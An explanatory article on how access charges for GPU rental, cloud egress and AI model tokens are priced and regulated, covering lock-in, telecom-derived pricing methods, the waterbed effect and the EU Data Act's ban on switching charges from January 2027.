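# Access charges for computing power, cloud and AI model services: how they are set, regulated and phased out

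## What do customers pay for cloud computing and AI models, and why would a government intervene?

Cloud computing customers rent processing power, storage and software over a network instead of buying and running their own machines. The largest sellers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. For AI, customers also rent time on GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and pay to use finished models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. People who work on AI policy call the processing capacity behind these services "compute".

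An access charge is any price for using, connecting to or leaving a compute, cloud or model service. Governments have begun to intervene. The EU's Data Act bans charges for switching provider from 12 January 2027, the UK's competition regulator has obtained voluntary cuts to charges from AWS and Microsoft, and public programmes subsidise computing time for researchers and small firms. The reasons for intervening depend on how the different charges in a cloud bill affect one another.

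### One customer's bill

A hypothetical software company keeps its systems in AWS's Northern Virginia region, trains its own small model on rented GPUs, and sends harder questions to an OpenAI model.

GPU time is the largest item. Under AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, customers pay by the hour or the second with no long-term commitment. Those who need certainty can instead reserve a block of GPU time and pay for it up front. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the reserved rates as of August 2026: $5.19 an hour for one Nvidia H100 in the United States, $12.36 for the newer B200 and $14.04 for the B300. AWS mostly rents these chips eight at a time, so a machine with eight B200s costs $98.84 an hour. AWS had scheduled its next price revision for October 2026, so the rates may have changed since.

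Prices for AI computing have already changed a good deal. In June 2025 AWS cut the on-demand price of H100 machines by up to 45%, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). Reserved prices later rose. In January 2026 AWS raised the rate for one type of machine with eight H200 chips from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. A second rise of about 20%, reported in Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), took effect on 1 July and brought the hourly rate to $47.76, 38% more than at the start of the year. AWS attributes its revisions to supply and demand.

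Sellers price model use by the token, which is a piece of text. A token averages about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The customer pays one rate for the tokens it sends (input) and another for the tokens the model writes (output). OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens as of November 2026, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40 too, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version.

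The rate for a single model varies with how the customer uses it. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, has a standard rate of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges half as much for work that can wait and twice as much for a faster mode. OpenAI lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's input rate from $8 to $0.40 per million tokens when a customer resends text that it has recently processed and kept. OpenAI also adds 10% on its recent models to keep processing within a chosen region, and Anthropic adds the same to keep it in the United States.

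Storage is a smaller charge. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte (GB) per day, or about $3 a month, to store the files that its models search. The first gigabyte is free.

The last item is data transfer. AWS, Microsoft and Google let data in from the internet for free and charge the customer an egress fee when it goes out. On Microsoft's *Bandwidth pricing*, as of December 2026, the first 100 GB a month are free, and data leaving North America or Europe then costs $0.087 per GB, falling in steps to $0.05 at the largest listed volumes. Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* starts at $0.12 per gibibyte (a unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte) for data going to North America or Europe on the default network. A cheaper tier that uses the public internet starts at $0.085 after a free allowance. AWS also gives 100 GB free. Sean (2026), in *Cloud Egress, Explained*, an article for an investor site,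 found a paid rate of $0.09 per GB out of Northern Virginia in AWS's price file of 17 November.

Distance does not explain the egress fee, because AWS charges $0.02 to copy a gigabyte from Virginia to its own region in Ireland or Singapore, as Sean also found. That is less than a quarter of the price of sending it to the internet. Microsoft also charges $0.02 a gigabyte between its regions within Europe or within North America. Customers therefore pay far less to spread out within one provider than across two, though this doesn't prove that providers earn a large margin on egress, since they may pay other networks to carry outbound traffic.

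At these list prices, a month for the invented company looks like this:

| Item | Use in the month | List price | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | Eight B200s for 240 hours | $98.84 an hour for all eight | $23,722 |
| Model input | 500 million tokens | $8 per million | $4,000 |
| Model output | 100 million tokens | $40 per million | $4,000 |
| File storage | 101 GB for 30 days, 1 GB free | $0.10 per GB per day | $300 |
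| Data in | Any amount | Free | $0 |
| Data out | 10,100 GB, 100 GB free | $0.09 per GB | $900 |
| Total | | | $32,922 |

Egress fees make up less than 3% of this bill. The share would be larger for a video service and smaller for a laboratory that only trains models. A customer like this one can easily overlook the fee until it wants to move a large amount of data.

Big customers rarely pay list prices. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and Microsoft warns that the actual price depends on the customer's agreement. The usual arrangement is a committed-spend discount, in which the customer promises to spend a set sum over a period in return for a lower price. AWS calls its version Savings Plans and extended them to B200 machines in June 2025. At CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, such contracts cut the price by up to 60%, according to CloudZero, which sells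 software for tracking cloud costs. CloudZero also describes an expanded agreement under which Meta will take about $21 billion of capacity from CoreWeave through December 2032, or roughly $260 million a month.

A customer that has committed to a level of spending may owe money if it leaves early. Suppose the invented company had committed to spend $240,000 with AWS over a year and wanted to leave after eight months, having spent $160,000. Its contract might make some or all of the remaining $80,000 payable at once. This payment is an early termination penalty. It is separate from an egress fee, although both fall due when the customer leaves, and a law that abolishes one may still allow the other.

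### Lock-in

A customer is locked in when a rival offers a better deal but moving would cost more than the deal saves. The prices above can be enough on their own to lock in the invented company.

The company's training job takes eight B200s for 240 hours, which costs $23,722 at AWS. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* lists eight B200s at $68.80 an hour, and CloudZero reported the same rate in 2026. The job would cost $16,512 there, a saving of $7,210. (The saving depends on the chip, since CoreWeave's on-demand price for eight H100s is higher than AWS's reserved price.) But the job needs 100,000 GB of training data, which is stored in AWS. The company's ordinary traffic has already used up nearly all of the most expensive price tier for the month, so AWS charges for most of the transfer at its next two rates, $0.085 and $0.07 per GB. The egress fee comes to $7,619, so moving the job to CoreWeave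 would cost the company about $410 more than staying with AWS, plus the cost of an engineer to set it up.

How long the lock-in lasts depends on whether each job needs new data. If the company ran the same job every month on the same data, it would pay for the copy once and save $7,210 each month after that, so the fee would delay the move by a few weeks at most. If each month's job needed a fresh 100,000 GB, the company would lose money by moving the job every month. Sean similarly argues that the charge on data a customer keeps sending matters more than the charge for a single exit.

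Free exit offers do not help the invented company either, because it wants to keep most of its work at AWS and run only one job elsewhere. AWS waives the fee for eligible customers who move all of their data off AWS, or off one of its services, and Microsoft gives credits to customers who leave Azure. Customers generally pay the ordinary fee for parallel use, which means running services with two or more providers at once, except in places where regulators have secured lower rates.

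Two other costs also discourage the move. If the company has a committed-spend discount, any spending it moves to CoreWeave no longer counts towards its commitment. The company would have to make its software run on a second cloud, and a couple of weeks of an engineer's time could use up the $7,210 even if egress were free. A government that abolishes the egress fee therefore removes one barrier, and how many customers then move depends on how high the others are.

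### The case for intervening

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ended its *Cloud services market investigation* on 31 July 2025 with a recommendation to consider special regulatory status for Microsoft and AWS. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (31 March 2026) reports that AWS and Microsoft each receive up to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud services. Google is third and significantly smaller. Because 40% is an upper limit, the combined share of AWS and Microsoft may be less than 80%. These shares cover cloud services in general, so they don't show who has market power in GPU rental, where specialists such as CoreWeave compete, or in the sale of AI model use.

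The CMA found that both companies have significant market power, and that egress fees and technical barriers discourage customers from switching or using a second provider. It also found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers on its own cloud, which makes that software more expensive to run on their clouds than on Azure.

Lock-in harms more than just the customers who pay the fee. If few customers can move, a cheaper rival wins little business, and the incumbent has less reason to cut its prices. Lock-in also reduces resilience, because a business that finds it hard to run on two clouds has no alternative when one of them fails. The main argument for a public rule is that no single customer can fix these problems by negotiating a better contract.

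There are several arguments against intervention. UK customers told the CMA that they value AWS's and Microsoft's products and that any remedy should preserve them. Egress fees are a small part of many bills. Prices for the strongest AI models fell in 2026 with no regulator setting them. The hardest question is whether egress fees are what keeps customers from switching. After AWS and Microsoft offered to lower these fees in the UK, the CMA wrote that the effect on customer choice "remains to be seen" and asked for further steps to make applications easier to manage across clouds. It also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least to a degree. If they do, egress fees will be a larger share of the remaining obstacles.

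### Three settings in which a public body shapes the price

Governments have reasons besides competition to care what computing costs. Compute governance means steering AI through rules on who gets computing power, how much and on what terms, including price. Public bodies influence that price in three settings, with a different aim in each.

Rules on private providers are meant to promote competition. The regulator wants the charge for leaving a provider, or for using a second one, to be low enough that customers can act on a better offer. It doesn't need to care whether a GPU-hour costs $5 or $12, as long as rivals are free to undercut each other.

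Public computing programmes aim to widen access. A government buys or builds computing capacity and offers it to people the market serves badly, such as university researchers and small companies. The relevant price is what the user pays per GPU-hour, which may be zero. The CMA wrote that decisions on whether to sponsor domestic computing capacity belong to government, as do broader questions of industrial and security policy.

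A government might restrict computing power because it thinks very large training runs are dangerous and wants fewer of them, or wants to know who is behind each one. It could use a charge to discourage these runs or to pay for supervision, and it could also restrict access without changing the price. AI companies already restrict some of their own models, and they can screen customers with or without charging them more. OpenAI, for example, sells two specialised models through a scheme called Trusted Access. GPT-6 Cyber, for security work, costs twice as much as the general GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6 Rosalind, for the life sciences, costs the same as Astra.

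These aims can conflict. Lower prices help competition and widen access, but they may work against restraint because they can let careless developers, as well as universities, afford more GPU-hours. Low egress fees also make it easier to divide work among several providers. A regime that relied on each provider to report its heavy users could then miss a customer who stayed under the reporting limit at every one.

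A charge meant to restrain the largest developers could also reduce access for smaller users. A charge of $2 per GPU-hour would add 16% to AWS's reserved price for a B200. A company that can commit $21 billion to a single supplier might pay it without cutting back, while a university group on a fixed grant would have to run fewer experiments.

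## How can an access charge be set?

An access charge can be based on what a service costs, what the seller gives up by providing it, or what customers are willing to pay. Economists developed most of the methods for telephone networks, where new companies needed the incumbent's lines to reach customers. For the same GPU, these methods can produce charges that differ by several dollars an hour.

| Method | Charge per unit | Main effect |
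|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | Cost of supplying one more unit | Fills spare capacity but doesn't pay for the equipment |
| Long-run incremental cost | Full added cost of the service, equipment included, divided by units sold | Pays for the equipment if the assumptions about its life and use are right |
| Cost plus a margin | Recorded cost × (1 + margin) | Covers the seller's costs but rewards high ones |
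| Efficient component pricing | Cost of access + profit the owner loses on its own sales | Keeps out less efficient rivals and preserves any monopoly profit |
| Ramsey pricing | Marginal cost + a mark-up that is larger where demand responds less to price | Recovers shared costs with little lost use, mostly from captive customers |
| "Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms | No fixed formula | Leaves the amount to negotiation, guidelines and courts |
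| Market price or auction | Price at which demand equals capacity | Gives capacity to the customers who will pay most |
| Zero | Nothing | Removes the barrier, but the seller must recover the cost elsewhere |

The marginal cost of using an idle GPU is roughly the cost of the electricity. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw one kilowatt, and electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, an extra hour of use costs the owner about $0.10. Any customer who values the hour at more than that should have it, since the chip would otherwise do nothing. But an owner that charged $0.10 for every hour would never recover the price of the chip. Similarly, once a provider has built its network, carrying another gigabyte costs it very little until the links fill up and it has to buy more capacity.

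Setting the charge at recorded costs plus a percentage margin lets the seller recover its costs, but also rewards it for spending more. With a 10% margin, a company that spends $2 on each GPU-hour earns $0.20, and one that spends $3 earns $0.30. Regulators who want to avoid rewarding waste therefore base the charge on what an efficient supplier would spend today rather than what the seller spent in the past.

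### The cost of a GPU-hour

The best-known forward-looking method comes from US telephone regulation. After 1996 the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told states to price access to local telephone networks at "total element long-run incremental cost" (TELRIC). PastPaperHero's *Verizon Commc'ns Inc. v. FCC*, a study aid for law students, describes this as the long-run incremental cost of each part of the network plus a share of forward-looking common costs. States had to assume the most efficient technology currently available and the cheapest layout, given the existing locations of the incumbent's exchanges.

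The same approach works for a GPU. Suppose each GPU costs $40,000 including its share of the server and network, investors require a return of 8% a year, and customers rent the GPU for 70% of all hours. The $40,000 is plausible for an Nvidia H100, since Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, puts a single card at $25,000 to $35,000 without the server.

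The owner can recover its money in equal annual payments, as a bank does with a mortgage:

annual charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the capital, r the yearly return and n the number of years the chip earns revenue. If it earns revenue for four years, the annual charge is $12,077. The chip is rented for 6,132 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so each rented hour must earn about $1.97. If it earns revenue for only two years, the annual charge is $22,431, or about $3.66 per rented hour. These charges exclude power and staff costs.

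| Assumed life of the GPU | Capital cost per hour at 70% utilisation | At 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | $3.66 | $2.85 |
| Three years | $2.53 | $1.97 |
| Four years | $1.97 | $1.53 |
| Six years | $1.41 | $1.10 |

The calculated cost depends most on the chip's assumed life. Halving the four-year life adds $1.69 to the figure, while raising the required return from 8% to 12% adds only $0.18. A regulator can check a chip's price against an invoice, but has to estimate how long the chip will be worth renting, which depends on when better chips arrive and how much demand there is for old ones. Two regulators working from the same accounts could therefore defend charges that differ by a factor of nearly two.

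Equal payments are also a simplification. If newer chips push down the rent for this one by 20% a year, the owner has to collect more at the start. Over four years, a charge with the same present value starts at $2.61 an hour and falls to $1.34 in the last year. A flat cap of $1.97 would then cause the owner a loss, because the cap would limit the charge in the first two years and competition would push it below the cap in the last two.

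### Market prices and shortages

There is no single market price to compare with these costs. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article on the site of the computing marketplace Akash, found on-demand H100 rates from about $2 to $12 an hour. Most rates for a single GPU were between $2 and $7, and one aggregator put the median near $3.39. Using the example's figures, a regulator that assumed a four-year life would conclude that the median rate is 72% above the capital cost of $1.97, while one that assumed two years would conclude that it is 7% below the capital cost of $3.66.

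GPU rents rose sharply in the spring of 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported a 40% rise in H100 rents and attributed the shortage to demand for AI models, including Anthropic's, and to newly funded AI companies seeking capacity. Rents for the newer B200 more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95, according to an index cited by the venture capitalist Tunguz. Prices kept rising later in the year, with AWS's reserved H100 rate going from $5.19 in August to $5.97 by the October update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

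Longer price series are harder to interpret because the mix of chips on offer changes. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted prices at 75 providers and found that the median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of that rise may come from the arrival of expensive models such as the B300. SemiAnalysis tries to limit this problem in its own indexes by using a weighted mean that is less affected by sudden changes in the mix (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

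Prices for older chips suggest that a two-year asset life is too short for recent purchases, at least while the shortage lasts. Sarı's median for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100 and the A100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 over the same two years. The median for still older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, but those chips remained on the market. If demand fell, old chips might lose their value quickly.

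In a shortage, a cost-based fee below the market price leads customers to request more GPUs than are available. Suppose a provider has 1,000 to rent. At $5 an hour customers want 1,000, and at $1.97 they want 1,600. If a regulator imposes the lower price, someone has to decide which 600 requests to refuse. The provider could run a queue, set a quota for each customer, draw lots or favour its existing clients. Public computing programmes, which often charge subsidised rates, face the same choice. A cheap rate also gives successful applicants a reason to resell their hours at $5 and keep the $3.03 difference, so the rules would have to forbid resale.

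An auction avoids the administrative choice. The provider can accept the 1,000 highest bids and charge every winner the same price, equal to the highest losing bid. The GPUs then go to the bidders willing to pay the most. Willingness to pay is a good guide to the GPUs' value when the bidders are companies with similar means, but a poor one when a bank bids against a university laboratory. High prices also encourage investors to build more capacity, and a price cap weakens that incentive.

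### Charging a competitor

Some sellers compete with their own customers. Suppose a cloud company rents out GPUs and also sells an AI model that runs on them, and a rival wants to rent the same GPUs to sell its own model. For each hour the rival rents, the cloud company may lose a sale. In practice, Microsoft charges its competitors AWS and Google for software that they offer on their own clouds.

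The efficient component pricing rule, named after the economists William Baumol and Robert Willig in some of the literature, adds the lost profit to the charge:

a = b + (p − c)

Here a is the access charge, b is the cost of giving access, and p is the owner's retail price. The owner's retail cost, c, is everything it spends to supply the retail service, including its own use of the input. The bracket is therefore the profit the owner loses when a rival takes a sale from it. Baumol and Sidak, in *The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors* (1994), proposed the rule for local telephone companies that sold access to long-distance carriers while offering some toll calls themselves. They wanted a proper relation between the profit a company earns from supplying access to itself and that from selling access to competitors.

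In a hypothetical example, a GPU-hour costs the cloud company $2 and running the model service on it costs another $1, so the total cost, c, is $3. The company sells the service for $5. The rule sets the access charge at $2 + ($5 − $3) = $4. A rival that can run the service for $0.90 has a total cost of $4.90 and can undercut the cloud company's $5 price, while a rival that needs $1.10 has a total cost of $5.10 and stays out. The case for the rule is that only a rival more efficient than the cloud company can enter profitably.

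The rule is a problem if the $2 of profit in the $5 price comes from monopoly, because it preserves that profit. The owner makes $2 whether it sells the service itself or rents the GPU to the rival. Even the efficient rival can't sell below $4.90 without losing money, so customers save at most $0.10. With an access charge of $2, the same rival could sell at $2.90. A less efficient rival that needed $1.50 to run the service could still sell at $3.50 and save customers $1.50, but component pricing keeps it out. Economides and White's *Access and Interconnection Pricing* focuses its critique on this situation, in which the monopolist's price already exceeds its marginal cost. If competition has brought p down to c, the bracket is zero and the rule sets the charge at cost.

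The $2 also overstates the loss if some of the rival's customers would never have bought from the owner. Armstrong, Doyle and Vickers (1996), in *The Access Pricing Problem*, showed that the opportunity cost falls when the two products differ or when the rival can bypass the owner's facility or substitute other inputs. If only half of the rival's sales are taken from the owner, the charge in the example falls from $4 to $3. A later variant makes the charge depend on the rival's retail price. In the model in *Pricing Access to a Monopoly Input*, retail prices were lower under this variant than under marginal-cost access, so the effect on customers depends on which version a regulator adopts.

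In a dispute between Telecom New Zealand and its competitor Clear Communications, the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, accepted the rule as consistent with New Zealand competition law. Baumol and Sidak welcomed the decision in their epilogue to *The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors* (1995). EU competition law deals with the relation between access and retail prices through the concept of a margin squeeze, in which a dominant company leaves too small a gap between the two for its rivals to survive. In the example, any access charge above $4 would squeeze out a rival exactly as efficient as the owner. In September 2026, the European Commission adopted new guidelines that cover margin squeeze and refusal to supply, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026).

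### Spreading shared costs

Cloud companies spend much of their money on buildings, security and software that all their customers share. If a company charged each customer only the cost of serving that customer, it couldn't cover these shared costs. Ramsey pricing, also called Ramsey-Boiteux pricing, spreads them in the way that reduces use the least. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, describes it as the most efficient method for a utility that can't perfectly tailor its prices to each customer or use multi-part tariffs.

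In the simplest version, the mark-up as a share of the price is k divided by the elasticity of demand. Elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and k is a number that the regulator raises until revenue covers the shared costs. Suppose k is 0.2 and a GPU-hour has a marginal cost of $2. A research group with an elasticity of 2 pays a mark-up of 10% of the price, which makes the price $2.22 per GPU-hour. A company with an elasticity of 0.5, whose use is less sensitive to price, pays a mark-up of 40%, which makes the price $3.33.

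Ramsey pricing would often justify a high egress fee, but it is a weak argument for fees that themselves prevent switching, because it takes demand as given. A customer moving its data has little choice about how much to transfer, so its demand is inelastic and Ramsey pricing would assign it more of the shared costs. But its demand may be inelastic only because it is locked in. A competition regulator wants that customer to be more willing to leave, and a high egress fee makes it less willing.

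### "Reasonable compensation" in the EU

Legislators often require "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms without choosing a pricing formula. The phrase comes from the licensing of patents that companies must use to comply with a technical standard. On its own, it does little to determine the price, since a seller might defend any price between marginal cost and component pricing as reasonable.

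The EU's Data Act requires holders of data from connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, to share it with companies chosen by the user, and lets the holders ask for "reasonable compensation". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the calculation of reasonable compensation* (2026) are a draft method for calculating the amount. The consultation on the draft closed on 20 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on calculation of reasonable compensation*. The Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* followed on 29 October, with voluntary model contracts that also cover compensation. These measures are a working example of a cost-based fee for a digital service, though they don't set the price of a GPU or of cloud egress.

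The method has two branches:

- A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), or a non-profit research organisation, pays no more than the direct cost of its own request. The data holder can't add a margin. The recipient loses this protection if it has a partner or linked company that is too large to be an SME.
- Any other recipient pays the cost of making the data available and possibly a margin, which reflects what the holder invested in collecting or producing the data.

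Chargeable costs must be incremental, objective, measurable and proportionate. A holder can charge for the staff time a request takes, for transmitting the data, and for any anonymisation the request requires. It can't charge for converting data out of an unusual format when the law already requires a common one, or for storage it would have needed anyway.

The margin is also limited. A carmaker that has already recovered the cost of its sensors through the price of the car should not charge for them again. The margin may shrink or disappear if the recipient's use doesn't affect the holder's business, and the holder may ask whether the recipient intends to compete with it. The method resembles component pricing in that lost business can justify a higher charge. But the holder is not allowed to ask about the recipient's expected profit in order to demand a share of it.

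The charge can also depend on how long the equipment lasts and how many recipients share its cost. Suppose a data holder spends €100,000 on a portal that lasts five years and serves 50 recipients, and that each request costs another €400 to fulfil. A small company pays at most €400. A large one might pay €400, a €2,000 share of the portal and a margin. If only 20 recipients use the portal, each share rises to €5,000. The Commission suggests tying the write-off period to the life of the equipment, estimating the number of recipients conservatively and adjusting the rates periodically, without making the first recipients pay disproportionately more.

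The draft is inconsistent about overheads. The Commission calls it illegitimate to pass on overhead and sunk costs, but later explains how to divide "upfront and overhead costs" among recipients. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, objected that the requirements for overhead and one-off costs were disproportionate, and asked for clearer concepts of cost, investment and margin. The treatment of overheads matters in practice because the data holder has to absorb the small company's unpaid share of the portal's cost or find someone else to pay it.

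### The waterbed effect

A seller forced to lower one charge may raise another, which economists call the waterbed effect. Any cap can cause it, including a cap of zero. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how the EU's ban on switching charges will replace the current rule, which limits those charges to cost. Providers will then have to cover the cost of the required work from other revenue.

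The best evidence comes from mobile phones. When someone calls a mobile from a landline, the landline company pays the mobile operator a termination rate for completing the call. The caller can't choose the mobile network, so the operator has a monopoly over calls to its own subscribers. It can charge a high rate and spend part of the profit on cheap deals to attract more subscribers.

*Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony* (Genakos and Valletti, 2009 working paper; journal version 2011) models a subscriber's bill as the cost of service, minus the profit on incoming calls, plus a mark-up that depends on competition. If operators compete and everybody already has a phone, cutting the profit on incoming calls by €1 per subscriber raises the bill by €1. The bill rises by less if some people would give up their phones when prices rose.

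Genakos and Valletti tested the model by comparing mobile operators in more than twenty countries over six years. Regulators introduced their caps at different times and with different severity, so the comparison could separate the effect of the caps from the general fall in phone prices. They measured the total bill for three fixed patterns of use so that changes in calling habits wouldn't distort the results. They also relied on regulators having capped termination rates but not retail prices, which meant that a cap should affect bills only through the termination rate.

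Regulation cut termination rates by about 10% and raised retail prices by about 5%, or roughly €25 a year per subscriber. Operators' profits also fell, so they did not pass on the whole loss. Vodafone, which had an interest in high termination rates, funded the research and later cited it against further cuts. The result is more credible than a simple before-and-after comparison because regulation took effect at different times, but estimates of the price increase range from 2% to 15%.

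The effect later faded. Genakos and Valletti, in *Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation* (2015), extended the data to 27 countries and to the end of 2011, by which time the caps were much tighter. The cap for the two largest French operators, for example, fell from 14.94 cents a minute in 2004 to 2 cents in 2011. Genakos and Valletti estimated that a 1% cut in the termination rate raised bills by 0.76% in 2002 to 2006, but by 0.08% over the whole decade, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

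Genakos and Valletti attribute the change to calls between mobiles. When the charge for these calls falls, an operator receives less for incoming calls from other mobile networks but also pays less for its customers' outgoing calls, and competition can turn this saving into lower bills. In Britain, calls from landlines to mobiles and calls between different mobile networks each totalled roughly 16 billion minutes in 2005. By 2012 there were more than four times as many minutes between mobile networks. A 1% cut in the charge raised bills by about 0.3% over the decade where mobile traffic was still low when regulation began, but had no measurable effect where it was already high.

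Cloud egress may be closer to the earlier case. Providers don't generally pay each other a termination rate on every gigabyte, so a cap on egress fees would lower a provider's revenue without lowering other providers' costs. A provider that now uses egress revenue to offer cheaper GPUs or storage might raise those prices. But easier switching would itself increase competition, which a cut in termination rates doesn't do directly.

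Even a complete waterbed effect would be modest for many customers. The company in the first section's example paid $900 of its $32,922 monthly bill for egress. If its provider abolished the fee and recovered all the money from the other items on the bill, the prices of those items would rise by about 2.8%. The company would pay the same total but no data charge for moving work elsewhere, so the cap could still make switching easier. Customers who send little data out would pay more.

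### The investment objection

The main objection to cost-based fees is that they discourage investment. Capping fees at cost takes away an investor's gain when demand is unexpectedly high but leaves them with the loss when it falls short. The technology writer George Gilder, quoted by the Cato Institute, criticized the American telephone rules for "privatizing the risks and socializing the rewards".

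The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. F.C.C.* (2002). Incumbent telephone companies argued that TELRIC ignored what they had actually spent, and that it set rates so low that entrants would always rent lines rather than build their own. The FCC replied that entrants had invested $55 billion in telecoms facilities between 1996 and 2000, according to Quimbee's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. The Court upheld the method. It rejected the argument that "cost" could only mean past cost, and held that the incumbents had not shown the FCC's choice to be unreasonable, according to the Court's syllabus.

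Entrants invested $55 billion, so the claim that they would never build was wrong, but the figure doesn't show how much they would have built under different rules. It also excludes investment by incumbents and comes from years when telecoms investment was booming generally. The Court ruled that TELRIC was legally reasonable, not that it was the best economic policy, and it applied a doctrine of deference to regulators that it abandoned in 2024.

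Later evidence supports part of the objection. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Grajek and Röller (2012) studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years. They found that access regulation reduced investment by individual carriers and across the industry, after accounting for the possibility that investment also influences regulation. In slides for a 2011 seminar, they disclosed that Deutsche Telekom, an incumbent with an interest in the result, initiated and supported the work. This makes replication desirable, but the breadth of the data still gives the result some weight.

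In their later study of mobile networks, by contrast, Genakos and Valletti found no sign that a decade of cuts in termination rates had reduced operators' profits or investment, although they warned that their profit data were noisy. The difference may be because a fixed-line access rule lets an entrant rent a network it might otherwise build, while a termination cap only changes what existing networks pay each other.

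In cloud computing, the effect of a cap depends mostly on the size of the capped charge. Egress fees are a small part of most AI bills, so capping them should have little effect on whether a company buys more GPUs. A cap on the price of a GPU-hour would apply to the revenue that pays for the chips, so misjudging how long they will earn revenue would be expensive. If a regulator set the capital charge at $1.97 per GPU-hour, assuming a four-year life, and the chip stopped earning revenue after two years, the owner would recover only about $21,500 in present value on its $40,000. If the regulator instead allowed $3.66 and the chip earned that rate for four years, the owner would recover about $74,300.

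## What does EU law stop cloud providers charging from January 2027?

From 12 January 2027, a cloud provider may not charge customers in the EU for the work the Data Act requires it to do when they leave. The ban covers the egress fee for moving their data out. It does not cover the provider's ordinary prices or early termination penalties, and customers who use two clouds at once may still have to pay for data that moves between them. Nordqvist reported on 4 December 2026 that the ban was still due to start on 12 January.

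The Data Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It also covers non-EU providers that serve EU customers. The European Parliament and the Council signed it in December 2023, and the signed text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks them against the original text.

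### Which charges count as switching charges

Article 2(36) of the Data Act defines a switching charge as one that a provider imposes on a customer "for the actions mandated by this Regulation for switching" to another provider or to equipment on the customer's own premises. This includes egress fees for transferring data out during the move, but not standard service fees or early termination penalties.

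Whether the ban applies therefore depends on where the data is going. A company that sends web pages to its visitors isn't switching provider, so the ban doesn't affect the fee for that traffic. The company in the first section's example would still pay $900 a month for its ordinary outbound data if it were an EU customer. Copying data between two AWS regions isn't switching either.

A customer doesn't have to leave a provider altogether. Recital 85 treats moving a single service out of a larger contract as switching in some circumstances. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they don't create duties on their own.)

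The ban applies to "data processing services", which give on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources. Ordinary GPU rental fits this description. A provider that builds a cluster for one AI company could argue that the pool isn't shared, or that the service is custom-built and therefore exempt.

It is less clear whether a customer who pays for an AI model by the token is using a data processing service. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2024, last updated January 2026) counts online software as a data processing service if it has the features in the definition. But it distinguishes customers of such a service from people who only use a function that the service makes possible, such as listening to music. A company that sends questions to a model might belong in either group.

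The answer makes little difference to egress fees. The 100 million output tokens in the first section's bill cost $4,000 but amount to about 0.4 GB of text. At $0.09 per GB, the egress fee would be less than four cents.

### The cost cap and the disclosure duties

Until the ban begins, Article 29 allows "reduced switching charges", which may not exceed the provider's costs that are "directly linked to the switching process concerned". Providers may not add a margin. This was probably deliberate, because the Act expressly allows companies a reasonable margin when they supply certain data to public bodies.

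Article 29 has no formula for calculating the cost. Suppose a provider spends $1 million a month on a network that carries 50 million GB. Its average cost is $0.02 per GB, so moving a customer's 100,000 GB would cost $2,000. If the network has spare capacity and each extra gigabyte costs only $0.002 to carry, the same move costs $200. The words "directly linked" and "concerned" favour the lower figure, because the provider would have paid for most of the network whether or not this customer left. But a provider could reply that it built the capacity partly to serve transfers like this one.

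Before a customer signs a contract, providers must also give clear information on standard service fees, early termination penalties and, until the ban begins, reduced switching charges. Where relevant, they must warn customers about services that are very complex or costly to leave. They must publish all this on their website or make it easy to find in some other way.

The list in Article 29 doesn't include egress fees for parallel use. A provider might have to disclose them as part of its standard service fees, but the Act is unclear on this. Article 29 also doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about a termination penalty. Customers need to know how the penalty is calculated to compare two offers, so a warning that one "may apply" wouldn't help them.

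### When did the cap begin?

Article 29 allows reduced charges from 11 January 2024, the day the Act entered into force, but under Article 50 the Act as a whole applies only from 12 September 2025. It is unclear whether a customer who left during the 20 months in between had a right to a cost-based fee.

The European Commission takes the earlier date, saying in its FAQ that providers had to limit switching charges to cost from 11 January 2024. Without this reading, the date in Article 29 would have no purpose. But the Commission warns that the FAQ is not its official position and adds no requirements to the law.

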